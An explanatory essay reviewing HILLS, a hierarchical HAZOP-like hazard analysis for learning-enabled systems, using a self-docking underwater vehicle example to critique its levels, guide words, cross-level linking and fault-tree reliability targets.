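# HILLS: a hierarchical HAZOP-like safety analysis for systems with machine-learning components

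## How a HAZOP works, and why machine learning makes it harder

HILLS (Hierarchical HAZOP-Like method for Learning-Enabled Systems) is a procedure for finding hazards in machines that rely partly on machine learning. The paper that introduced it, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, uses "learning-enabled system" to mean a physical system, such as a robot or a vehicle, whose control software got some of its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. HILLS adapts the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from its intended behaviour. Yi Qi, Wei Huang, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool and Philippa Ryan Conmy of Adelard, a London firm within NCC Group, presented HILLS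 in July 2022 at AISafety, a workshop of the IJCAI-ECAI artificial intelligence conference in Vienna.

The paper's example comes from SOLITUDE (Safety Argument for Learning-enabled Autonomous Underwater Vehicles), a project that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2020 to 2022. A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Making one requires first listing what could go wrong with the system, and HILLS is a way to make that list. According to the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* page, the project aimed to extend existing safety arguments to deep learning and to demonstrate the result on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon. Xiaowei Huang led the project, and Zhao was a co-investigator.

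### The four steps of a HAZOP

The first step is to settle the scope of the study and form a team. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, the team would include the engineers who designed the process, electrical systems and instruments, and preferably the manager who will run the plant. The chair should know HAZOP well and be independent of the operator. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes.

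Next the team needs a representation of the system. For a chemical plant, this is usually a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and sensors. The team divides the diagram into nodes, which are parts with a function, such as the pipe that carries cooling water to a condenser. The designer explains the design intent of each node, meaning what it is for and how it should operate. The team compares everything against this intent in the rest of the study.

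In the third step the team looks for deviations. It takes an attribute of the node, such as flow or temperature, and combines it with a guide word. "No" and "flow" give "no flow". The New South Wales guidelines list seven basic guide words, which come from the Chemical Industries Association:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen at all | No forward flow |
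| More | Too much of some quantity | Pressure too high |
| Less | Too little of some quantity | Temperature too low |
| As well as | The intended thing happens, with an addition | Impurities in the stream |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens | One ingredient missing from a mixture |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Flow runs backwards |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | Corrosion, or the wrong catalyst |

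Fourth, the team asks what could cause each deviation, what hazard would follow and what mitigation would help. A hazard is a source of potential harm, and a mishap is the harm itself. If the existing safeguards look good enough, the team should write them down, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance, and move on. If they don't, someone gets the job of fixing the problem after the meeting. The meeting is for finding problems, and under the guidelines, the team should avoid getting stuck on solving them.

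The same guidelines illustrate a finished row with a fictional refinery, which boils waste kerosene in a column and turns the vapour back into liquid in a water-cooled condenser. The node is the cooling-water line, the deviation is "no flow", and the cause is a failure of the water supply. The hazard is rising pressure in the condenser and the column, because the vapour no longer condenses. A vent would relieve the pressure, but the team does not want to rely on it. The team recommends a high-pressure alarm that shuts off the furnace gas, and asks for further study of a backup water supply, a temperature sensor on the vent and a different routing of the water. The later study finds that the sensor and the rerouting are enough and that the backup supply is not worth having.

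The refinery's minutes, though, record this fault as "high pressure" rather than "no flow", because the team was examining the condenser at the time. The loss of water appears in the cause column. Both versions are correct, since the same physical fault can be recorded under different guide words depending on which node the team is examining. This is harmless within a single study, because the same people wrote all the rows, but it becomes a problem when guide words have to connect separate studies, as they do in HILLS.

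### Where the method came from, and where it falls short

HAZOP began at the British company ICI, which was having trouble with the much larger chemical plants it was building in the 1960s. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of starting it up. According to *Trevor Kletz*, The Chemical Engineer's profile of ICI's former safety adviser, a production manager named Ken Gee took "critical examination", a technique for questioning management decisions, and applied it to the design of a phenol plant. The work took three days a week for four months and uncovered many unforeseen problems. Qi and colleagues credit the method to H. G. Lawley, whose 1974 article described it in the open literature, but ICI staff had a fully developed version by 1968. The wider chemical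 industry adopted HAZOP after an explosion at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974.

There is some evidence that HAZOP works. Crawley describes a 1984 HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform, which found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in equipment that separates gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. On Deepwater Horizon, the seal in the equivalent equipment did blow out and released gas into the drilling area. This is one favourable case chosen by an advocate of HAZOP, so it doesn't show how often such studies miss hazards.

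Computer control forced the first big adaptation of HAZOP, because computers fail differently from pipes. When one input/output card breaks, a plant can lose several control and information channels at once. Engineers developed CHAZOP for computer-based systems, and Andow wrote guidance on it for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1991. Burns and Pitblado's PES-HAZOP, for programmable electronic systems, followed in 1993. In 1996 the UK Ministry of Defence made the approach a defence standard, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics*, which is now inactive. Pitblado and colleagues had already suggested a three-tier HAZOP in 1989, covering first the conventional plant, then its computers, then human factors, with different guide words at each tier. The idea of layered HAZOPs is therefore more than thirty years older than HILLS, although none of those tiers dealt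 with a trained model.

A long-standing complaint about HAZOP is that its results depend on who takes part. ICI commissioned the method to fix that fault in its earlier design reviews, according to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, but the same page lists reliance on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge as a disadvantage of HAZOP itself. Guide words make sure that somebody asks about "no flow", but the team may still not know that a certain valve tends to stick. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, warn that even after much effort, a team can't be certain it has found all the important scenarios. Németh and Cameron (2018), in *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems*, also cite a lack of imagination in study teams and confusion over how a deviation spreads from its cause to its consequences.

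A HAZOP of a typical chemical process takes one to eight weeks, and plants with more than 200 diagrams take considerably longer, according to Elhosary and Moselhi's 2025 conference paper, *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports*. Crawley has seen mental fatigue overtake a team in less than five minutes, after which the only remedy is to stop. HAZOP also concentrates on single failures. For combinations of failures, ASEMS Online suggests more detailed techniques such as fault trees, which are diagrams that show how component failures combine to make a system fail.

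### What a learned component changes

A HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only where something departs from the design intent. This is easy to accept for pipes. In an example from ASEMS Online, a ship takes on fuel at 500 litres per minute and a pressure of at most 3 bar, so everybody in the meeting knows that "more flow" means more than 500 litres per minute.

The underwater vehicle in SOLITUDE has to find a dock and steer itself in. It recognises objects with YOLO, a neural network that takes an image and outputs the names and positions of the objects in it. The network learned from images that people collected and labelled, not from rules an engineer wrote for what a dock looks like. Training adjusted the network's internal numbers until its outputs roughly matched the labels.

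Suppose the vehicle then fails to recognise the dock. The camera and cable may be fine, and the software may be running as its programmers wrote it. The fault could date from months earlier, when somebody labelled images wrongly, let bad data into the collection, or ended the training too soon. An attacker could also have tampered with the training data. A team that studies only the vehicle can write "misclassification" in the cause column, as Qi and colleagues do. But some remedies depend on how people built and trained the model, and a diagram of the vehicle has no node for that.

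This also affects who should be on the team. The New South Wales guidelines suggest adding a research chemist when a plant uses a new chemical process. By the same reasoning, a HAZOP of this vehicle needs someone who knows who labelled the images and how they were gathered, and that person may have no experience with submarines. Qi and colleagues assume that a suitable group of experts exists.

Qi and colleagues also want teams to examine the inside of the network, since its layers may fail to pick out useful features of an image even when the development process went well. This is harder, because it isn't obvious what such a failure deviates from. Engineers deliberately choose some things about a network, such as the number of layers, and a team can reasonably ask whether they chose badly. But the values that a middle layer computes result from training, and nobody wrote down beforehand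 what they should be, so the layer has no counterpart to the 500 litres per minute. A team can see that the final answer is wrong and try to work out which layer contributed most, but it has no correct output for that layer to compare against. "Deviation from design intent" therefore seems to lose much of its meaning here, and new guide words would not solve that problem.

### The four research questions

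Qi and colleagues set out the design problem as four research questions. The first is how to reduce the complexity of a learning-enabled system so that HAZOP can handle it. They propose dividing the system into three levels (the whole system, the making of the model and the inside of the model) and running a HAZOP on each. Their reason is that HAZOP has succeeded on "relatively simple" systems, but those systems include refineries and oil platforms, which are not simple. When a plant is too big for one study, process engineers already split it into smaller units and hold separate meetings. The underwater vehicle probably has far fewer parts than a refinery, but some causes of its hazards lie outside the vehicle, in a dataset or a training run. Dividing the analysis by level is a sensible way to address those causes, whether or not it reduces complexity.

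They then ask how to define the nodes at each level. HAZOP teams normally divide a system by function, which works for a camera or a data cable. For a model, the team first has to decide what counts as a function, which could include labelling images or extracting features from them. Naming these functions goes some way towards opening the inside of a network to study. But it is harder to say what each function should do when it works correctly, and the research question covers only the naming.

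The third question is whether machine learning needs new guide words. Qi and colleagues expect most of the familiar ones to remain useful, but note that they are unproven for machine learning and might miss some deviations. Words such as "more" and "less" need new meanings when they describe a flow of data. A new word is worth adding if it leads a team to a fault that the old words would have missed, which can't be judged from a list of words alone.

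The last question, how to connect the findings across levels, arises from the answer to the first. Once a team has analysed the labelling of images separately from the movement of the vehicle, it has two tables and must show how a wrong label in one leads to a dangerous path in the other. The connection might be causal or not, certain or only probable, and Qi and colleagues leave open which formalism should express it. Németh and Cameron's complaint about deviations and their consequences concerned ordinary HAZOPs, in which cause and effect usually share a row, and splitting the study into levels makes the problem worse.

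### Are the older methods obsolete?

HILLS keeps HAZOP's team of experts, its four steps, and its nodes, attributes and guide words. Its tables still have columns for causes and mitigations, and Qi and colleagues say that at the level of the whole system it largely follows HAZOP. This is good evidence against the claim in their introduction that the new character of machine learning makes conventional methods such as HAZOP, CHAZOP and PES-HAZOP "obsolete". In their conclusion they say that HILLS "complements" HAZOP, which is a much weaker and more accurate claim.

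The stronger word has some basis, but "incomplete" would have been better. The New South Wales guidelines list the dangers that a CHAZOP should look for, including poorly specified requirements, badly considered modifications, random hardware faults and disturbances in the power supply. Nothing on the list would prompt a team to ask who labelled the images, so a CHAZOP alone would have missed a whole class of causes in the underwater vehicle. But the vehicle still has circuit boards and a power supply, and those still fail in the ways that CHAZOP was designed to find.

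Because HILLS reuses HAZOP, it also depends on the people who take part and requires a lot of their time. A team that adopts it may now have to complete three studies instead of one.

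## Carrying out the analysis at three levels: an underwater vehicle that docks itself

The docking run begins when a user sends the vehicle a command. Cameras and other sensors collect data, which the vehicle transmits for preprocessing. The YOLO network then looks for objects in the images, and a path planner uses the result to steer. Qi and colleagues mark data transmission, data preparation and path planning as stages an outsider could attack.

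The project's full scenario also included deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to plan the vehicle's movements. Qi and colleagues leave this out for lack of space and cover only perception, the part of the vehicle that interprets camera images. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues tested related methods from the same project on a simulated underwater vehicle and used a ground vehicle for physical trials.

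### Dividing the work into nodes

The example has 11 nodes:

| Level | What the team examines | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole vehicle and its user | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML lifecycle | The making of the model | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | The inside of the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

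A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose for a network or its training, such as the number of layers. Deployment means putting the trained model into use in the vehicle.

Many of the nodes correspond to blocks in a diagram of the docking run. Labelling has no block, because people label the images long before the vehicle enters the water. The diagram also includes path planning, with a warning that attackers could target it, but path planning has no node because the analysis covers only perception. Still, the most prominent hazard at the system level is that the vehicle follows a bad path, so a team analysing a real vehicle would have to add a node for the planner. Qi and colleagues expect teams to adapt the nodes to their own system.

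The paper prints only part of the worksheets and refers readers to the project's code repository for the rest. All the printed system-level rows concern data transmission, and all the printed inner-level rows concern feature extraction.

### The whole vehicle

One system-level row concerns the flow of data from the camera to the classifier, the software that decides what an object is. The guide word "no" and the attribute "action" give the deviation "no action". If the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it around, so the hazard is an "erratic trajectory" that could take it into an unsafe area. The cause is a momentary loss of sensor data. One mitigation is an acoustic guidance system, which doesn't need the camera. The vehicle could also follow a pre-mapped route, or keep the maximum safe distance whenever it is uncertain.

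If the sensor data are permanently lost, the worksheet lists a different hazard, "insufficient energy/power", and recommends a monitor that checks the camera for blank images. Qi and colleagues don't explain how a camera failure leads to a shortage of power. Perhaps the vehicle drains its battery searching for a dock it can no longer see. But the vehicle could also drift without a camera, as in the first case, and the printed row omits this.

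The "no action" row has the same quirk as the refinery's minutes. The node is a data link, whose obvious failure is "no data", but the worksheet puts the missing data in the cause column and uses the deviation to describe the vehicle's movement. Another row gives "loss of communication" as the hazard that follows from a "wrong value". This seems reversed, since a communication fault is more likely to cause a wrong value than to result from one.

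The hazard "erratic trajectory" appears at several nodes. Qi and colleagues suggest that a hazard that appears repeatedly may occur more often and so may deserve higher priority, once the team has considered its severity. However, the number of rows is a poor measure of frequency, because splitting data transmission into two nodes would make the hazard appear in more rows without making the vehicle more likely to move erratically.

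### The making of the model

At the lifecycle level, three of HAZOP's guide words get new meanings. "Part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting, while "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data. With "less data", a team might ask whether the training images include enough docks in murky water. Neither "less" nor "more" appears in a printed row. "Part of" appears once, in "part of data washing", meaning incomplete data cleaning. This can leave values in the wrong range, and the mitigation is a consistency check.

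Suppose somebody labels a picture of a rock as a dock. The worksheet records this as the deviation "wrong label" at the labelling node, with a user's mistake as the cause and "low prediction accuracy" as the result. Qi and colleagues call this result a latent hazard because a bad label can't damage anything until a network trained on it helps to steer a vehicle.

The first mitigation is to check the labels against what the images show. The second is to keep the classifier's reliability on critical objects above a threshold, which the paper writes as "X" and leaves unset. The threshold would also catch errors unrelated to labelling. The reference to critical objects matters because a network that confuses rocks with docks could still have high average accuracy if rocks were rare in the test images.

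Attackers can also corrupt the training data. The worksheet covers this in a row at the data collection node, with the deviation "attacked", the threat "data poisoning" and the cause "input data is contaminated". The mitigation is to detect bad data from its provenance, a record of where each item came from. It makes sense to treat poisoning separately from careless labelling, even when both produce the same wrong label, because a spot check has a fair chance of finding careless mistakes, but an attacker can choose changes that look innocent.

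However, a mitigation listed in the worksheet may not work. For example, the worksheet recommends defensive distillation, which trains a network to be harder to fool, against attackers who add a calculated disturbance to the vehicle's input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already found that this defence does not significantly increase robustness, and *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade it. Filling in a HAZOP-style table involves no step that would catch such an error, so the team needs somebody who follows research on attacks.

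The row on backdoors has a different weakness. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The worksheet places it at deployment and gives a disturbance in the input as the cause. An attacker does set off a backdoor that way, but often plants it earlier by tampering with the training data. A team that relied on this row could miss the best time to prevent the attack.

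Localisation is the clearest misfit at this level and belongs at the system level. The worksheet lists "no localisation" as a deviation, the loss of the position estimate as the latent hazard and a sensor breakdown as one of the causes. But Qi and colleagues define latent hazards as coming from levels that involve no hardware, which rules out a broken sensor. Localisation also happens while the vehicle is at sea, whereas labelling and data collection are steps in developing the model. The suggested mitigation, a route mapped in advance, is copied word for word from the system level.

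### The inside of the model

Qi and colleagues treat each layer of a network as a node if the network has up to five layers. In a larger network, they group layers into blocks by function and treat each block as a node. They don't explain the five-layer cutoff, but it makes little practical difference for a vehicle like this one, since image-recognition networks usually have far more layers. They divide YOLO into two blocks, one for feature extraction, which picks out useful patterns in an image, and one for object detection.

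One row for the feature-extraction node begins with the deviation "wrong extracting". The latent hazard is that the network loses information from the image, and the cause is an unsuitable setting in a pooling layer. A pooling layer shrinks the data by summarising small neighbourhoods, often by keeping only the largest number in each square of four. This makes the network faster, but a distant dock may cover only a few pixels, and repeated pooling could remove the details that distinguish it from a rock. The worksheet recommends considering whether the network needs a pooling layer, or choosing a more suitable type.

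This is reasonable advice for almost any image-recognition network, but it isn't specific to the vehicle, the water or the dock. Other rows are just as general. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network, and one row lists the "dying ReLU problem" as a possible result of setting it too high. A ReLU is a simple function that outputs zero for any negative input, and it "dies" when it outputs zero for everything and stops learning. The remedy given is to choose a suitable learning rate. Another row gives adding layers as the remedy for a network that has too few. A more useful row might give the distance at which pooling makes the dock unrecognisable and describe how the vehicle would respond.

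The causes printed at this level also overlap with the lifecycle level, which already has a node for hyperparameters with the deviation "wrong setting". The causes are the number of layers, the learning rate, the size of the image patch that a layer examines at once, the pooling settings and "wrong hyperparameter setting". Developers choose all of these, so a team that studied the hyperparameter node carefully could have found them without analysing the inside of the network. The inner level adds an account of what a bad setting does inside the network, which may help engineers recognise the fault.

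None of the causes in the worksheet is a fault in the network's learned values, although those values make the network hard to analyse internally. The closest the worksheet comes to addressing them is a suggestion to use explainable AI, a group of methods for working out what influenced a network's output, to find the layer responsible for an error.

### Does machine learning need five new guide words?

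For the two lower levels, Qi and colleagues introduce five guide words. Each has a close relative among the older ones:

| New word | Meaning in HILLS | Closest older word |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A wrong setting or data value | Other than |
| Invalid | An invalid data value or flow, possibly in conflict with another component | Other than |
| Incomplete | An incomplete data value | Part of |
| Perturbed | External attackers disturbed the data | As well as, or other than |
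| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Part of, or no |

"Wrong" doesn't seem to cover anything that "other than" would miss. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) examines which classic guide words suit machine-learning perception in vehicles. It puts incorrect classification under "other than", and one of its examples is a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) also uses "other than" for an operator who changes the wrong parameter. "Wrong" is plainer English, which may help a team new to HAZOP. But it isn't specific to machine learning, and HILLS itself uses "wrong value" at the system level.

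"Incomplete" nearly duplicates "part of", which HILLS has already redefined to mean an incomplete definition or setting. "Invalid" is a little more useful. If the vehicle is 30 metres down, a depth reading of 20 metres is wrong but plausible, while a reading of 20,000 metres is invalid and software can reject it automatically. "Other than" covers both readings, but a separate word for invalid ones might remind a team to add that check.

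An "incapable" label also differs from a "wrong" one. If an image is so murky that nobody can tell whether it shows a dock, the labeller has not made a mistake, and checking the label again won't help. Yet the worksheet lists the same two mitigations for both, and it doesn't address the harder question of what to do with the image. Throwing it out avoids a bad label, but if the team throws out every murky image, the network will learn only from images of clear water.

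The best case is for the guide word "perturbed". Strictly speaking, it describes who caused a deviation rather than what the deviation is. An attacker who adds a faint pattern to an image has produced an ordinary "as well as". But a team discussing "as well as" could think of dirt on the lens and never consider an attacker. Molloy and McDermid make the same argument for the one word they add, "intermittent". They accept that it could be a special case of "no", but argue that an explicit prompt encourages people to consider it.

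Their word is also an example of a good addition. It covers an object that the system detects, misses and then detects again, or that it keeps putting in different classes. Before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, its software repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. An underwater vehicle could have a similar problem if it detected the dock only intermittently. HILLS has a row for a momentary loss of sensor data, but none of its five new words would lead a team to ask what happens when the camera works but the network's output keeps changing.

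Extra guide words also take up time. The two lower levels have eight nodes, so five more words add 40 combinations even if each node has only one attribute. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applied six guide words to nine conditions and counted 54 possible deviations for a single task of a walking-aid robot, and warned that too many guide words can make a study less useful. Of the five HILLS words, only "wrong" and "incapable" begin a printed row. The worksheets also use "attacked" and "imprecise", which the HILLS paper never defines as guide words. "Attacked" seems to have replaced "perturbed", since Qi and colleagues say they record "perturbed dataset" as an attack.

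### When can the team stop?

The team starts with the whole vehicle and works down. Qi and colleagues assume that mitigation is easier at higher levels, so they let the team skip the inner level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards at the other levels. The same reasoning would let a team stop after the system level.

The assumption is doubtful. An acoustic guidance system is extra hardware to buy, install and power, while correcting a batch of labels may take an afternoon. The stopping rule also conflicts with the paper's argument for having three levels. Qi and colleagues write that a system-level analysis alone cannot identify deviations in how a model is made, and that even a thorough study of that process does not remove the need to analyse the model's inner workings. If that is right, a team that stops early cannot know that it has found all the hazards.

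The rule could still work if the safeguards did not depend on the cause. A latent hazard can do harm only through the vehicle, so a good enough safeguard on the vehicle would cover even causes that nobody had found. For example, if the vehicle approached every object so slowly that a collision would do no damage, it would matter much less whether an incorrect label or a faulty cable had made the network fail.

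Some of the worksheet's safeguards are much narrower than this. The camera monitor detects blank images, so it won't catch a clear image that the network has misread. The vehicle keeps a safe distance only "if uncertain", and Molloy and McDermid note that machine-learning systems are often over-confident about inputs that were rare in their training data. If the training images included little murky water, the system might mistake a rock for the dock there with high confidence, and the vehicle would approach it. The team would have to examine the training data to find out whether the safeguard works, and that is done at the lifecycle level. A team that stopped after the system level would also miss the sensor breakdown that the worksheet lists under localisation.

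A team should therefore always study how developers made the model. Skipping the inner level is easier to defend, because the causes listed there are settings the team could already have found at the hyperparameter node.

The lifecycle level matters in accident investigations too. HAZOP normally takes place before a system enters service, but Qi and colleagues suggest that investigators could also use HILLS after an accident, with video or other recordings of what the system did. A video of the vehicle steering past the dock wouldn't show that somebody mislabelled the training images a year earlier. To find that out, investigators would need the dataset and its labelling records, so the developers would have to keep both.

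## Linking the findings and setting a reliability target

Qi and colleagues suggest connecting the tables from the three levels by comparing their guide words or by drawing a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain events and their probabilities. Neither method reliably links a wrong label to the vehicle's movement. Dong and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the HILLS paper, get further with a fault tree.

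### Matching guide words

If rows at two levels share a guide word, the team should ask whether one deviation caused the other. The example in the HILLS paper is "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level. Qi and colleagues extend the rule to pairs in which one word includes the other, such as "no" and "part of". They would connect "no action" with "part of definition", which could mean that some training images have no label. They also connect words with similar meanings, such as "invalid" and "incompatible", although "incompatible" is not on their list of guide words.

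Linking the findings this way does little harm as a prompt for discussion. "No localisation" and "no action" seem related, since a vehicle that can't determine its position may well stop. But the worksheets list loss of sensor data as the cause of "no action" and a sensor breakdown as a cause of "no localisation". A broken sensor could therefore produce both deviations without either causing the other.

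The rule does worse on the other printed rows. "Wrong" begins one deviation at the system level, three at the lifecycle level and one at the inner level, so the rule produces seven pairs across levels. It correctly links "wrong setting" to "wrong extracting", because a bad hyperparameter can spoil feature extraction. But it also links "wrong value" to "wrong label", even though the worksheet attributes the wrong value to broken hardware or to conflicting or late information. "Attacked" appears only at the lifecycle level, so the rule doesn't link poisoned training data to any other deviation.

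The rule also misses the mislabelled dock, because an erratic trajectory appears under "no action" and "part of action", and neither shares a guide word with "wrong label". However, Dong and colleagues put misclassification under "wrong value" in their own worksheet and list erratic navigation as one consequence, so a team using that worksheet would find the connection. As in the refinery's minutes, the guide word depends on which node the team was examining, and here that determines whether the team finds the link.

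Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. They conclude that their rule works only in the ideal case where the words are identical, and leave other cases to future work. This admission undermines their inclusive and similar pairs, whose words are not identical. Even identical words can mislead, as "wrong" does in "wrong value" and "wrong label".

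The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of causation. Under the rule, the deviation at the higher level may be the main reason for the latent hazard at the lower level. Taken literally, a vehicle's failure to act at sea could explain why somebody left images unlabelled months earlier. Elsewhere, Qi and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, which is more sensible. They trace the vehicle's hazards down to the lifecycle level and blame low accuracy on polluted data or too little training. The rule's direction could make sense if developers retrained the network on images from earlier trips, since a drifting vehicle might bring back poor images, but the paper doesn't describe any such retraining.

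Comparing the subjects of the rows would be better. "Low prediction accuracy" is a result in the lifecycle table, and "misclassification" is a cause of accidents to the vehicle. An engineer would recognise that the two are connected, whatever the guide words were.

### The Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, an arrow from one event to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Each event with incoming arrows needs a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events it depends on. If all the events are yes-or-no, the table needs four probabilities for an event that depends on two others and 1,024 for one that depends on ten. Qi and colleagues expect experts to supply these numbers.

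Qi and colleagues show a fragment of a network that covers the two lower levels and contains threats, their causes, and mitigations for those causes. The probabilities are only illustrative, and they call the practical use of such networks in HILLS an open challenge. They say the higher level is hard to include because some of its concepts are too abstract to express as variables. This is surprising, because "the vehicle came within two metres of the dock" is much easier to measure than "inappropriate hyperparameter". The fragment also has no event for a hazard or a mishap, so even with accurate probabilities it could not give the probability of a collision.

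It could still help a team reason about causes. In one pattern in the fragment, a single mitigation applies to two causes. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that cause A is a batch of wrong labels (0.1) and cause B is incomplete data cleaning (0.2). The two are independent, and an alarm sounds whenever at least one occurs.

The alarm stays silent only if neither cause occurs, so the probability that it sounds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Once it has sounded, the probabilities of A are:

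| What the team knows | Probability of wrong labels (A) |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1 |
| The alarm sounded | 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36 |
| The alarm sounded and B occurred | 0.1 |

The alarm makes wrong labels more likely because something must have set it off. When the team discovers that the data cleaning was incomplete, that fully explains the alarm, and the probability of wrong labels falls back to its original one in ten. An investigator who stops looking after finding one fault would therefore still have a one in ten chance of missing the other.

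Qi and colleagues describe this pattern as a way to infer how one cause may influence the other, but incomplete cleaning has no influence on the labels here. Only the team's knowledge has changed. They also equate observing a mitigation's effectiveness with having its probability table. The team chose the numbers in that table in advance, so it learns something new about A or B only when the alarm sounds.

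Their other pattern is a threat with two causes beneath it, one at the lifecycle level and one at the inner level. If the team doesn't know whether the threat has occurred, finding one cause should make it suspect the other. For example, again using invented numbers, suppose that the threat has a probability of 0.5, and that each cause has a probability of 0.8 if the threat occurs and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each cause then has an overall probability of 0.45, but finding one raises the probability of the other to 0.72.

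The paper also suggests setting the probability of such a threat to 100%, which removes the dependence between the two causes. Each cause then has a probability of 0.8 whether or not the team has found the other, because finding one reveals nothing new about the threat. Assuming an attack is reasonable for a team that wants to know how well its defences would hold up, but that team can't use the same network to work out whether an attack has happened.

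### From a HAZOP row to a fault tree

Dong and colleagues begin with the safety properties that matter to a vehicle's stakeholders. For example, an inspection vehicle must keep a safe distance from underwater structures ("assets"). They carry out a HAZOP on the ways the vehicle could violate these properties, and repeat it if a mitigation introduces a new property.

One row covers the data that pass from the object detector to the obstacle-avoidance and path-planning software, a handover that has no node of its own in HILLS. The deviation is "wrong value" and the cause is misclassification. The consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from assets, a collision and a failed inspection.

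The row can't go straight into a fault tree, because a deviation may have several causes and consequences and a HAZOP table doesn't show what happens between them. Dong and colleagues therefore add a step called hazard scenario modelling, in which the team writes out the chain of events from a cause to a consequence. Their example leads from the misclassification of an asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. A chain like this might begin when the network mistakes a pipe for a floating ball. The avoidance software then allows too little room, the planner draws a path too close to the pipe, and the vehicle follows it.

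Next the team combines the chains into a tree. The violation of a safety property is at the top, and basic events, such as a misclassification or a propeller failure, are at the bottom. The team joins events with an AND gate if all of them must happen for the failure to spread, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. The chain that starts with a misclassification becomes one path in the tree for the loss of a safe distance.

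With a probability for every basic event, the team can calculate the probability of the top event. It can also work backwards from a tolerable probability for that event to the reliability each component needs. Usually more than one combination of component reliabilities would meet the target. *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (Zhao, 2021) describes the task as finding the most practical one through repeated what-if calculations. For instance, a better backup sensor may be cheaper than a better network. If the network falls short of its target, the developers retrain it and assess it again.

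This connects the classifier to the vehicle without matching guide words. The published chain stops at misclassification, without tracing it to the person who labelled the images. But a numerical target would give the lifecycle study a goal, because developers could correct a batch of labels, retrain the network and measure whether it was closer to the target.

### How reliable must the classifier be?

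The HILLS worksheet recommends keeping the classifier's reliability on critical objects above "X", and a fault tree could supply the missing value. Suppose that the vehicle loses its safe distance only if the classifier misidentifies an asset and an acoustic backup also fails. This is an AND gate, so if the two failures are independent, the team multiplies their probabilities. Suppose also that the backup fails once in 100 encounters with an asset, and that the tolerable rate for losing the safe distance is one in a million encounters. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability of misclassification per encounter, then:

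*p* × 1/100 < 1/1,000,000, so *p* < 1/10,000

X would be 99.99%. If the backup failed once in ten encounters, X would rise to 99.999%, so nobody can choose a sensible X by looking at the classifier alone.

Showing that a network meets the target is harder than calculating the target. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 independent test encounters with no errors, which few operators of underwater vehicles could arrange at sea.

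The units matter as well. Dong and colleagues measure the probability of misclassification per random input, which for this vehicle means per image. They define it as

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network misclassifies the image *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(*x*) describes how likely *x* is to be the next image the vehicle sees. Mistakes on common images therefore count for more than mistakes on rare ones. For a safety target, the team should count only the mistakes that matter to safety. Mistaking a red traffic light for a green one is dangerous, while the reverse mainly wastes time.

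One encounter can produce many images, since YOLO can process up to 100 a second. If an encounter involved 100 images and one mistake were enough to cause trouble, the limit of one in 10,000 encounters would become roughly one in a million images. This calculation, like the definition of λ, treats the images as independent. But successive images of the same pipe look much alike, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. The per-image limit could then be looser, but the team would need data on whole encounters to know by how much.

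To estimate λ, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input falls into each cell and how often the network errs there, and add up the results. On an artificial problem with 62,500 cells, they got an estimate of 0.49%, although the network's error rate on test data was 1.8%. One possible reason is that in cells with no labelled data, they treat the network's majority vote as the correct answer, so a mistake that the network makes consistently counts as correct. They recognise that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. For images, there are far too many cells to check them all, so they modify the method to sample cells around real data.

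They also cover only classification, leaving object localisation, detection timing and object tracking for future work. A network that correctly recognises a pipe but misjudges its position could still cause a collision, so a complete fault tree would need a target for each of these functions.

### When failures share a cause

The calculation of X assumes that the classifier and the backup fail independently. If they don't, the calculation needs the backup's failure rate in encounters where the classifier has already failed. Suppose cluttered surroundings make both more likely to fail, and that rate is one in ten instead of one in 100. The classifier's limit then tightens from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, even if the backup's overall failure rate hasn't changed.

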